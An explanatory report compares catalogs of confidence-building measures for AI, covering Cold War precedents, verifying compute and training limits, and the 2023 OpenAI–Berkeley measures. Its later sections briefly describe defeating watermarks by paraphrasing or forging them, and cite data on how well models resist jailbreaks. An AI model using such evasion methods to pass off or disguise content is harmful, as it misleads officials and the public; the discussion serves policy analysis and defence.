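# Recurring and missing measures in catalogs of confidence-building measures for AI

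## What confidence-building measures are and how the catalogs are compared

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce mistrust or the risk of an accidental war. Examples include a direct line between two heads of government and a letter telling a neighbour about next month's army exercise. The United States, the Soviet Union and the states of Europe developed most of the classic examples during the Cold War. Diplomats later applied the idea to cybersecurity, outer space and biological research. Since 2021, think tanks, UN researchers, AI companies and governments have drawn up catalogs of such measures for AI. A catalog is a published list of several measures proposed together.

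The AI catalogs overlap a good deal. Sharing information about incidents, keeping a line open for emergencies and testing AI systems together all recur. The early catalogs for general-purpose AI contained far less about declaring how much computing power a state or company has, limiting the training of AI models, or having outsiders check either one, although other writers were already proposing these measures. The history of the term "confidence-building measure" suggests that it can include limits and inspections, so the definition probably doesn't explain why the early catalogs said so little about them.

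### CBMs and arms control treaties

Arms control treaties are legally binding and typically limit the weapons their parties may hold. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are usually only politically binding, and most work by changing what each side knows about the other. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) wrote that CBMs cannot replace arms control treaties and need not limit how a country develops or adopts AI.

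Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, similarly distinguished confidence-building from arms control when discussing the plan for an AI dialogue and an incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026. She treated both steps as confidence-building because, she argued, neither would restrain AI development or shift the balance of power, and neither comes with enforcement or verification.

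That works as a description of one agreement, but a limit or an inspection doesn't by itself make a measure arms control, because European states have agreed CBMs that contain both. The OSCE (the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the forum for the best-known set of CBMs) describes their original aim as early warning, transparency and the limitation of unusual military activities, rather than geographical limits on military holdings. On that view, CBMs differ from arms control because they cover what armies do rather than what they own. A separate agreement, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, dealt with the tanks and guns.

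### From the hotline to the Vienna Document

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how badly the United States and the Soviet Union needed a quick way to reach each other. Eight months later, they signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline, a teleprinter link between the two governments. The hotline didn't limit either side's forces or reveal anything about them, but during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 the United States used it to head off a misunderstanding about the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean.

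The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, another early CBM between the two superpowers, went further by combining restriction with notification. In her 2024 report *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same title as her earlier framing paper, Puscas describes it as an agreement to restrict military activities in international waters, with provisions on giving notice of naval exercises.

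The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language in 1975, when 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. They agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead, and could choose to invite observers. In its history of these measures, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes a "double voluntariness", because the Final Act was not legally binding and the Soviet Union insisted that the measures in it also be voluntary.

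The Helsinki procedures produced poor results, and SIPRI concludes that states could use them to intimidate as easily as to reassure. In spring 1981, with Poland in political crisis, four armies of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact exercised on Polish territory without notifying anyone, allegedly because the exercise stayed below the 25,000-troop threshold. That autumn the Soviet Union announced another manoeuvre but left out its name and the number of troops, apparently about 100,000, and described the location so loosely that it covered an area roughly the size of Poland. The other signatories had no right to go and count the troops.

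At Stockholm in 1986, the same 35 states fixed much of this. They called the new measures confidence- and security-building measures, and wanted them to be militarily significant and verifiable. The *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (U.S. Department of State, 1986) required states to give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, and to invite observers once it reached 17,000 troops. Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had 24 hours to reply, and inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request. A team of up to four then had 48 hours in the area. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, but within that quota it could not refuse. The Soviet Union did not signal that it would accept on-site inspection until late summer 1986, after more than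 two years of talks. The measures were politically binding, but the document was still not a treaty.

Numerical ceilings came last. The first Vienna Document, of 1990, built on Stockholm, and its successor added limits on how often a state may hold large exercises. Under OSCE's *Vienna Document 1992 of the negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1992), a state may hold:

- one exercise with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any two calendar years;
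- six a year with more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks but below that top level, of which at most three may exceed 25,000 troops or 400 tanks;
- three at the same time with more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.

The 1999 version stretched the two years to three and brought in armoured vehicles and artillery.

Even these ceilings are loose, because they limit the number of large exercises but not their size. SIPRI therefore stresses that the states never adopted an absolute ceiling. By the time the limits were introduced, states were already holding far fewer large exercises. The number of notifiable exercises fell from 48 in 1987 to ten in 1990 and one in 2003. Earlier, when limits would have mattered more, the United States had objected even to the word "constraint" because it might restrict military flexibility. The German Federal Foreign Office says the document was last updated in 2011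 and blames Russia for the lack of updates since 2016.

### How the UN and UNIDIR sort the measures

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps a repository of military CBMs from all regions of the world. In UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* there are five categories, with 95 numbered entries between them:

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | 31 | Advance notice of exercises and troop movements |
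| Observation and verification | 9 | Missions to verify information about forces |
| Military constraints | 27 | Limits on troop movements |
| Training and education | 9 | Teaching CBMs in military academies |
| Cooperation and integration | 19 | Joint search-and-rescue missions |

Constraints and verification together make up more than a third of the list, so the UN clearly counts limits and inspections as confidence-building measures. But many of the constraints, such as removing guard posts or covering artillery barrels, suit two neighbours with a tense border and are weak evidence of what great powers would accept for a new technology.

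In her 2024 report, Puscas uses a simpler division, between actions to take and actions to avoid. The actions to take are transparency and cooperation measures. Under transparency measures, a state gives others information about, for example, its laws, laboratories or planned rocket launches. Under cooperation measures, states set up contact points, hold consultations or train one another's experts. The actions to avoid are covered by constraint measures. She notes that states have promoted these less often in multilateral processes than in bilateral or regional ones, and her table of existing measures has only one example, the Vienna Document of 1999. Her scheme has no separate class for verification, and visits to launch sites, for instance, fall under transparency. Verification has its own heading here because checking is one of the things in dispute for AI. A verification measure is a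 procedure by which one party checks another's declaration or compliance without relying on its word.

Almost any CBM can be read as imposing some limit. For example, a state that promises notice of every large troop movement has, in a sense, promised to make no unannounced ones. Puscas therefore counts a measure as a constraint only if its original wording explicitly promotes restraint on capabilities or behaviour.

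Two of the European provisions illustrate the rule. The Stockholm notification is a transparency measure because it requires a government to notify the others in writing 42 days before exercising with 13,000 troops, but doesn't limit how often it may do so. The 1992 ceiling is a constraint because a government that has exercised with more than 40,000 troops one year may not do so again the next, however early it gives notice.

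A third provision is harder to classify. The Stockholm states agreed that they "will not carry out" an exercise of more than 75,000 troops unless they have already listed it in their forecast for the year after next. This is worded as a constraint, and SIPRI classifies it as one, but a government that plans far enough ahead can still hold any exercise it likes. We can therefore misjudge what a measure does in practice if we classify it by its wording. But two people who read the same sentence will usually classify it the same way, and that consistency matters more for comparing documents.

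### Frontier AI, compute and training limits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The 2023 catalog uses "foundation models", a somewhat older term for large models that developers can adapt to many uses.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. People measure it by counting either floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, or specialised chips.

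In a compute declaration, a state or company tells other parties what AI chips, data centres or large training runs it has. The nearest military precedent is the yearly exchange of information under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999). Each state reports the exact location of its units' headquarters and how many tanks, helicopters and guns each unit has. Other states may then visit to check the figures, with a quota of one visit a year for every sixty units, up to fifteen. A compute declaration on this model would list data centres and the chips in each, and other parties could visit to check the figures.

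A training limit is an agreed limit on the scale or kind of AI training, such as a maximum number of operations in a single training run. It resembles the ceiling on exercises because it restricts what a developer does. A cap on the number of chips a country may own would be closer to a classic arms control treaty. The wording rule also applies here, so a duty to report large training runs is a transparency measure even if it discourages some developers from starting them.

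### The catalogs and the scores

The comparison starts with *AI and International Stability*, a catalog for military AI that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published in January 2021 with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It then covers the 2023 catalog for foundation models from OpenAI and Berkeley, the list of possible measures in Puscas's 2024 report, and the catalogs for US–China talks in 2025 and 2026. It ends with the 2026 proposals for pacing, meaning an agreement to slow or schedule advances in AI, especially the automation of AI research.

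The documents compared here all propose several measures and address mistrust between competing states or developers. They come from different kinds of author and span the years in which attention moved from AI in weapons to frontier AI. The 2021 catalog and the pacing proposals are included partly for contrast. The 2021 catalog concerns military systems, where diplomats have long experience with limits, and the pacing proposals start from a limit.

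Each measure gets one of four scores in each catalog. A compute declaration might earn them as follows:

| Score | What the catalog would contain |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about declaring compute |
| Discussed but not proposed | A remark that states could declare their data centres, with no recommendation to do so |
| Proposed in general terms | A recommendation that states be open about their largest training runs |
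| Proposed with a procedure | A yearly report, on an agreed form and by a fixed date, of the chips in every data centre above a certain size |

The important step is from the third score to the fourth. UNODA calls the quality of the underlying procedures the key to effective CBMs, and the Helsinki experience supports this. Puscas reproduces a checklist that a UN expert group drew up for outer space in 2013: who should carry out the measure, what it is, why it has value, when and how to do it, and how to confirm that it was done. A proposal need not answer all of these questions to count as having a procedure, but it must specify at least who does what, and when or how. The Stockholm notification easily meets this standard, but a call for "greater transparency" is too vague to qualify.

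These scores come from only a handful of documents, and one more catalog could turn a majority into a tie, so percentages would mean little. The catalogs also aren't independent. Puscas cited Horowitz and Scharre in her 2022 framing paper, so she clearly knew their earlier work when she drew up her own list, even though the bibliography of her 2024 report includes neither their catalog nor the one from OpenAI and Berkeley. If incident sharing appears in five catalogs, each may have included it independently, or four may have borrowed it from the first.

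A measure's absence from a catalog is even harder to interpret. If a catalog omits training limits, its authors may have considered and rejected them, thought them hopeless for their intended audience, or never considered them. A search for catalogs of confidence-building measures will also tend to miss proposals for binding limits on training, because people who want such limits have good reason to publish them as arms control or verification research. A high score shows only how fully a catalog's authors developed a measure, not whether it would succeed or whether any government would agree to it.

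## The 2021 catalog for military AI, which did include limits

Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 catalog for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) contains several explicit limits. States could keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas, keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft and submarines. The catalog has nothing on declaring computing power or limiting the training of AI models.

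Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. They worried more about accidental war than about an arms race. They thought military spending on AI was still modest, but that competition could push militaries to field unreliable systems, which might encounter a rival's forces in a tense area.

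Four months earlier, *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney 2020) had described CBMs as arrangements for sharing information and increasing transparency. The 2021 catalog uses a wider definition, from Marie-France Desjardins's book *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, which covers communication, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. This definition allowed for both limits and inspections, but none of the measures in the catalog is an inspection.

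### Thirteen measures in three groups

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Broad measures | Promoting norms; Track II talks; talks between militaries; a code of conduct |
| Measures for AI's unreliability | Public statements on the importance of testing; openness about testing methods; international testing standards; shared civilian research on AI safety; an autonomous incidents agreement; marking of autonomous systems; off-limits areas |
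| Nuclear operations | Human control over launch decisions; no nuclear weapons on uncrewed launch platforms |

The broad measures are mostly ways to start a conversation. Track II talks, between experts who don't represent their governments, were already under way. Horowitz and Scharre considered them low-risk because they commit nobody to anything, which also limits what they can achieve. Talks between militaries could be more practical. For example, if one side planned to send an autonomous vehicle into a contested area, the other could ask how it would behave.

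The testing measures come closest to the shared evaluations in later catalogs, but each state would test only its own systems and tell the others something about its methods. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other countries to carry them out but doesn't publish its own.

The 2021 catalog presents all thirteen measures as ideas for further study and states that it isn't specifically advocating any of them. This report still counts a measure as proposed if the catalog lists it as a possible CBM, which seems fairer than taking that statement literally and scoring all thirteen "discussed but not proposed". All thirteen therefore score "proposed in general terms". None reaches the top score, because the catalog gives no notice periods, reporting forms or named contact points.

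### The autonomous incidents agreement

A government that sends a patrol boat into disputed waters can tell the captain to defend its claims but avoid starting a war. Horowitz and Scharre argued that no AI system of the time could follow such an instruction. Language models have since become much better at interpreting loose instructions, but two other problems remain however capable the system is. If an autonomous boat opens fire, the other side can't tell whether the boat's government intended the attack. And if the boat has lost its radio link, that government can't call it back.

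Their answer was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for aircraft and ships. It would have these parts:

1. States write down rules for how their autonomous systems behave when they meet other forces.
2. They share information about possible deployments of such systems in disputed areas.
3. Their militaries consult each other when questions come up.
4. They might also set up a hotline for dealing with incidents as they happen.

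The main model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The catalog also draws on prize law, the old European rules on capturing ships in wartime. Like an autonomous drone without a radio link, warships and privateers acted largely on their own once at sea, so the rules had to settle in advance which ships they could attack, how ships identified themselves and what happened to the cargo and crew.

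The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding. Ideally, its rules would be self-enforcing, like the ban on refusing to take prisoners, because an army that breaks that ban gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. A country could even start alone by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on. If every country did the same and kept its word, no autonomous ship would fire first.

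The 2021 catalog acknowledges some historical reasons for doubt. Prize law broke down in the First World War because submarines had to surface to obey it, which put them in danger. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued.

The idea still attracted some funding and attention. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement was feasible. At a project workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on CBMs for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before. Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, urged governments to negotiate an agreement while military AI was still taking shape. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, provided draft provisions for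 the United States and China, including radio frequencies on which crewed and uncrewed craft could communicate.

### The limits on areas and nuclear weapons

Off-limits areas count as constraints under the wording rule. States might ban autonomous military systems from a demilitarized zone, a commercial air route or waters that two countries claim. But a government may fear that keeping its systems out of disputed waters will weaken its claim to them. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expected the measure to work best where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have some arrangement for avoiding clashes there.

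The catalog has two nuclear limits:

- **Human control over launches.** Nuclear powers would agree that humans control every decision to launch. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly had a semi-automated version called Perimeter.
- **No uncrewed launch platforms.** Nuclear powers would agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, fighters or bombers. The ban covers only craft that can return from a mission, so ordinary missiles and bombs would still be legal. As far as the authors knew, no country had deployed such a craft, though Russia was reportedly developing an uncrewed undersea vehicle that might qualify.

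The platform ban seems to fall outside the catalog's own scope. The catalog excludes arms control, which it defines as agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons. A promise never to field a nuclear-armed drone bomber fits that definition quite well. The catalog probably calls the ban a CBM because it would require so little of states, none of which had such a weapon.

The catalog gives no way to verify either limit. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), which records a panel discussion that March, Horowitz called verification of AI's role in nuclear decisions "extremely tricky". But he thought an unverified declaration could still be worth having, because the Biological Weapons Convention has helped create a strong norm without a verification system. The catalog adds that cheating on the launch pledge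 would do little harm, since most states would sign only if they already kept humans in control. For the same reason, the pledge would change little at first.

Scharre told the same panel that the launch pledge was a bare minimum. If rivals couldn't agree even on that, he didn't know how they would agree on anything harder. The United States and China did reach that minimum in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

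The older nuclear limits have fared worse. New START, which capped US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Even so, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear operations may have better prospects than other agreements on AI or on nuclear weapons. It comes from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania center that Horowitz directed in 2021.

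### What the measures could cost

The catalog lists drawbacks for nearly every measure. Countries that publish their testing methods, agree on standards or share safety research may help a rival field more reliable and therefore more effective weapons. Horowitz and Scharre don't settle whether a reliable enemy weapon is more dangerous than an unreliable one, which presumably depends on the weapon. Markings that show how autonomous a system is could also backfire, because a rival that trusts a marking but misreads it may be worse off than one that never saw it.

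Limits carry greater risks. A country that held back on military AI because it trusted a code of conduct would be vulnerable if another country cheated. The 2021 catalog suggests that this might particularly worry democracies, which are often more likely to keep their agreements, and that states might therefore prefer a looser code that doesn't restrain anyone's capabilities.

Banning dead-hand systems could make nuclear war more likely in some circumstances. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may feel safer waiting if it knows retaliation is automatic. Without that assurance, it has a stronger reason to strike first.

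By contrast, the 2021 catalog describes the downsides of testing standards as small, partly because standards don't require a country to restrict its capabilities. So although the catalog includes limits, it presents them as the measures with the greatest downsides.

### Checking behavior instead of code

Horowitz and Scharre saw easier verification as an important advantage of rules about how autonomous systems behave, because other countries can watch what the systems do. A ban on a particular kind of software is hard to verify because outsiders can't easily see how a country has programmed a drone. But if a rule required autonomous ships to stay a certain distance from other vessels, a nearby crew could measure the distance without knowing anything about the code.

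How far this gets us depends on the rule. Shugart sorted the facts about uncrewed systems by whether outsiders can readily check them. His lists include:

| Can be checked | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Whether the system is autonomous or under remote control |
| Behavior in routine encounters | Whether it will shoot back if attacked |
| Visible weapons, on some systems | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |
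| Markings, lights and broadcasts | Which state owns or controls it |

Some limits in the 2021 catalog would be hard to verify. If an area is off-limits to autonomous drones, a rival that sees a drone there can't readily tell whether it is autonomous and therefore breaking the rule. Shugart's own version avoids much of this problem by suggesting exclusion zones for all armed uncrewed systems, autonomous or not. A promise to shoot only in self-defense is also hard to check until someone fires.

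The argument is weakest for the nuclear limits, because outsiders can't readily see whether a drone carries a nuclear weapon and can't watch AI at work inside a nuclear command system. Scharre and Megan Lamberth conceded the point about command systems in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They also noted that a state could change a system's behavior quickly with a software update, so months of good conduct are weak evidence of what a drone will do in a crisis. The argument therefore works best for routine encounters in peacetime and doesn't cover the catalog's clearest constraints.

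### Does the argument work for a data center?

When an autonomous boat cuts in front of a warship, the warship's crew can see the forbidden act directly, and in international waters they need nobody's permission to watch. But AI models are trained inside buildings, so a rival can see only indirect signs of the training. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites may detect the construction of data centers but are unlikely to distinguish those used for AI from the rest. Power use alone doesn't identify AI data centers either, because a site with 10,000 top AI chips draws about 10 megawatts, and several hundred data centers, perhaps more than a thousand, draw more than that, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

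In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found on simulated data that a meter outside the operator's control can pick up this rhythm, so training does have a kind of behavior that can be observed from outside.

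But someone has to install the meter, and the host country has to allow it. That amounts to an inspection, the part of Desjardins's definition for which the 2021 catalog listed no measures. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs, so a monitor who looks closely enough to check a training limit may also learn secrets. Observing a passing ship doesn't raise this problem. A power reading also can't show what the finished model will be able to do. The argument from observable behavior thus gives some support to limits on the size of a training run, which leaves physical traces, but much less to limits on the kind of model a developer trains.

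Scharre considered limits on computing power in a 2022 paper with Lamberth. They named four ways to deal with software that outsiders can't see: inspect it, limit a weapon's visible physical features, regulate its behavior, or restrict the chips and large-scale compute behind it. They were unsure how long the trend toward ever larger training runs would last, and they presented compute limits as arms control rather than as a CBM.

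The constraints in the 2021 catalog cover where autonomous systems may go, how they behave there, what weapons they carry and who decides to launch. Horowitz and Scharre thought expecting militaries to give up AI was as unreasonable as expecting them to give up computers or electricity. They looked for limits on the most dangerous military uses of AI rather than on building it.

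## The 2023 OpenAI and Berkeley catalog for foundation models

The 2021 catalog covered weapons that governments buy and command. Foundation models mostly come from private companies, so measures that cover them usually need those companies' help. In 2023, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted a workshop on such measures for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the results that August as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*. Puscas's two UNIDIR papers have the same main title.

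The proceedings recommend hotlines, information sharing and joint exercises. They propose no limits on AI. They include a section on verification but propose no way to check what a rival is training.

### Who met and which risks they chose

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, and Andrew Reddie founded the Berkeley lab. Their 21 named co-authors included staff from Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and CNAS. No named author listed a government or a Chinese institution as an affiliation, though some participants stayed anonymous.

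The authors named five ways in which foundation models could undermine a state's security:

- accidents, in which a system malfunctions;
- inadvertent escalation, in which leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and make a crisis worse;
- unintentional conflict, in which uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave keeps states from signaling their intentions clearly;
- the spread of weapons;
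- interference with diplomacy.

The catalog leaves out cyber risks on the grounds that the legal and diplomatic work on state behavior in cyberspace was already so extensive that the topic deserved its own forum. The omission is slightly odd, because several of the catalog's measures are modeled on examples from cybersecurity, including emergency response teams and a NATO exercise.

Most of these risks involve misunderstanding, which better information can reduce. The list doesn't include a race to build more powerful models or loss of control over one, the dangers that training limits mainly address. The paper also acknowledged that the risks from foundation models were still emerging or unconfirmed, so it argued largely from accidents with older technology.

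### Six measures or seven

The abstract lists six measures because it combines red-teaming with table-top exercises. The introduction lists those two separately, for a total of seven. This comparison uses seven because probing a model for flaws is different from rehearsing a crisis.

| Measure | What would pass, and between whom |
|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Urgent messages between governments |
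| Incident sharing | Reports of model failures and misuse, between companies or states |
| Model and system cards | A document on a model's uses, limits and test results, from its developer to outsiders |
| Provenance and watermarks | A signed record or hidden mark, from whoever makes AI content to whoever sees it |
| Collaborative red-teaming | Findings about dangerous abilities and flaws, among companies, governments and researchers |
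| Table-top exercises | Knowledge of each other's emergency procedures, among officials or Track II experts |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Test questions and examples of requests to refuse, mainly between AI companies |

All seven measures score "proposed in general terms". In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) wrote that each measure still needed a path to implementation, including a timeline, a division of roles between governments and companies, and staff with the authority to run it.

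### Hotlines and the call that China refused

When an AI system is involved in a military decision, the other side may not know whether a person or a machine made the decision, and a hotline would let them ask.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. By its account, the ship's Aegis system first identified the plane as military and later as civilian, but the crew accepted the first reading. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian but didn't speak up because he trusted Aegis more than himself. A call between governments would probably have come too late to save the plane, but it could have helped Iran judge afterwards whether the attack was deliberate.

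The main obstacle is that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (Ruwitch, 2023) reported that the two militaries had not resumed the talks China cut off after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan the previous August. China's defense ministry confirmed that Wei had declined and said the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023).

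The proceedings draw on that article for several explanations:

- Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, said China's military sees transparency as a disadvantage. It wants American forces to feel nervous when they patrol the South China Sea.
- Unnamed Chinese sources said Beijing regards hotlines as a way for the United States to normalize increasingly brazen behavior.
- Victor Cha, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said Chinese officers want to avoid blame and don't want to take bad news to their superiors.

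A July 2022 policy brief from Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, gives a more procedural reason. Senior Chinese officers may not speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until civilian leaders have approved what they will say. Civilian leaders can also be hard to reach. After a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane collided in 2001, Green recalled, President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin and failed.

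Shoker and colleagues concluded that a hotline may work only if both sides share values about the risks of foundation models and believe that CBMs reduce escalation. They hoped that incident sharing and joint exercises would help create that agreement. UNODA requires less agreement. States must share a desire to avoid escalation, but they needn't assess a situation in the same way.

If Cha or Pacific Forum is right, a shared view of AI wouldn't be enough, because the officer receiving the call would still lack a reason or permission to answer. Agreeing in advance on who may answer and what they may say without asking for approval might help more. The proceedings don't go into that much detail.

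### Incident sharing and system cards

The workshop's participants suggested a database for international security incidents caused by foundation models. It might focus on unusual vulnerabilities and on abilities that a model's developer hadn't expected. Aviation and healthcare collect similar reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid repeating them. Public databases of AI incidents existed by 2023, but they consisted mostly of press stories, such as one about a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon.

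The participants couldn't settle what counts as an "incident". It could be a model showing a dangerous new ability, such as designing a toxic agent, or people using an ordinary ability for harm on a large scale, as in a disinformation campaign. A company might discover the first kind in its own tests before anyone is hurt, and would have obvious reasons to keep quiet. The participants also left open why anyone would join a reporting scheme, and how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries use anonymized data and trusted third parties to help with such problems. Nearly two years later, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) still listed a common definition of an AI incident as something for states to work out.

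The proceedings cite Horowitz and Scharre's autonomous incidents agreement as a precedent for incident sharing. The 2023 measure includes that agreement's exchange of information but not its rules of behavior.

System cards help outsiders understand what a model can do and where it fails. In a card, the developer describes the model's intended uses, limitations and red-teaming results. The developer can do this without giving anyone else access to the model or revealing enough for a rival to copy it. For military systems, the catalog recommends that cards also cover the risk of operators relying on the system too much. It cites the dispute over a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon, but outsiders couldn't be sure how it and its operators had behaved.

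Readers have to trust the developer that what a card says is accurate. Cards often describe the base model, while the public gets a version that the developer has trained further, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. A military rival might exaggerate its model's abilities to deter an enemy, or understate them to keep an advantage. The catalog therefore calls for collaborative red-teaming to back up the cards. It also objects that many cards are posted on code-sharing websites that policymakers rarely visit.

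The proceedings also contain an idea that neither count includes. States could publish their procedures for testing and approving military AI, name the officials responsible, and define which capabilities need extra approval. The proceedings cite the US directive on autonomous weapons, whose drafting Scharre had led, as partial progress. Such a list of capabilities is the closest the proceedings come to a threshold, but each state would write its own list and could approve any capability it liked.

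### Provenance and watermarks

In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. The catalog predicts harder cases, including fakes that can hold a live conversation and series of fakes released between real events to build a false history. If leaders can't tell which recordings are real, they may act on a fake or dismiss real evidence.

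The proceedings describe two main remedies. The first is a signed record, attached to a file, that can show which AI model made the file and how people have edited it since. An industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC publishes a standard for these records. The second is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content. In text, the model produces certain unlikely word sequences that a detector can later find.

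Paraphrasing a text can remove its watermark, and saving an image as a JPEG removes some kinds. Attackers can also work out a watermark's hidden pattern and add it to genuine material. In a crisis this may be worse than removal, because a government could make a real video of its own troops look like an AI fake. Many developers won't use watermarks at all, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that material is genuine.

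Small developers may also be unable to afford the technology, and larger ones may worry about annoying customers. Some governments like tools that are hard to trace because they can use them against a rival without getting caught. Shoker and colleagues suggested that a state could still commit, even alone, to marking the AI content it uses in diplomacy and security. That would let others check official material, but it would do little about covert fakes, since a state that wants to deceive will leave the mark off.

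### Red-teaming, exercises and shared datasets

Collaborative red-teaming would show officials what foundation models can do before they have to deal with those capabilities in an emergency. The catalog gives two examples. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were due to open their models to public testing. NATO's cyber defense center runs a yearly exercise called Locked Shields, which more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended in 2022. Neither example involves rival states, since DEF CON was an American event for companies and the public, and Locked Shields belongs to a military alliance.

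In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an imaginary crisis. States can learn how the other side would respond and find gaps in their own plans. The catalog suggests that competitors could start with Track II exercises, and that UNIDIR and the NATO center could host future events. It names lack of trust as the obstacle to joint activities in general, which can make even a simulation hard to organize.

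Dataset and evaluation sharing is mostly for AI companies, which would exchange examples of requests that a model should refuse and tests of how well it refuses them. This would especially help small developers that can't hire many outside experts. The sharing is meant to reduce the danger that a model could help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

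The authors named two obstacles. American arms export rules restrict the sharing of some technical information with foreigners, so many companies test their models only on information that those rules don't cover. Refusals also work only against dangers that someone has already identified, so they may fail if a model discovers a new toxic compound. The authors argued for starting early, while the datasets could still consist of public but hard-to-find information.

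### Can safety research be shared on its own?

Sharing safety research with a rival is much less attractive if it also helps the rival build more powerful AI. Shoker and colleagues treated safety and performance as separate fields of research, because a model's performance can improve while its safety hardly changes. They argued that states and companies could therefore share safety work while withholding work that would make a rival's AI more powerful. As evidence, they noted that AI companies often publish their evaluations and provenance tools.

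The argument shows that performance can advance without safety, but sharing requires the reverse, that safety research can advance without improving performance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the best-known safety methods, doesn't meet that condition. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Bucknall and colleagues note that this also improves performance.

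Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested the separation with data. They gave 26 chat models an overall capability score based on 12 standard tests, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
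| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology | −0.88 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of chemistry | −0.81 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, and if anything slightly worse. This supports the 2023 catalog, because it suggests that making models refuse reliably is a separate problem. But the biology and chemistry results show that generally more capable models usually contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

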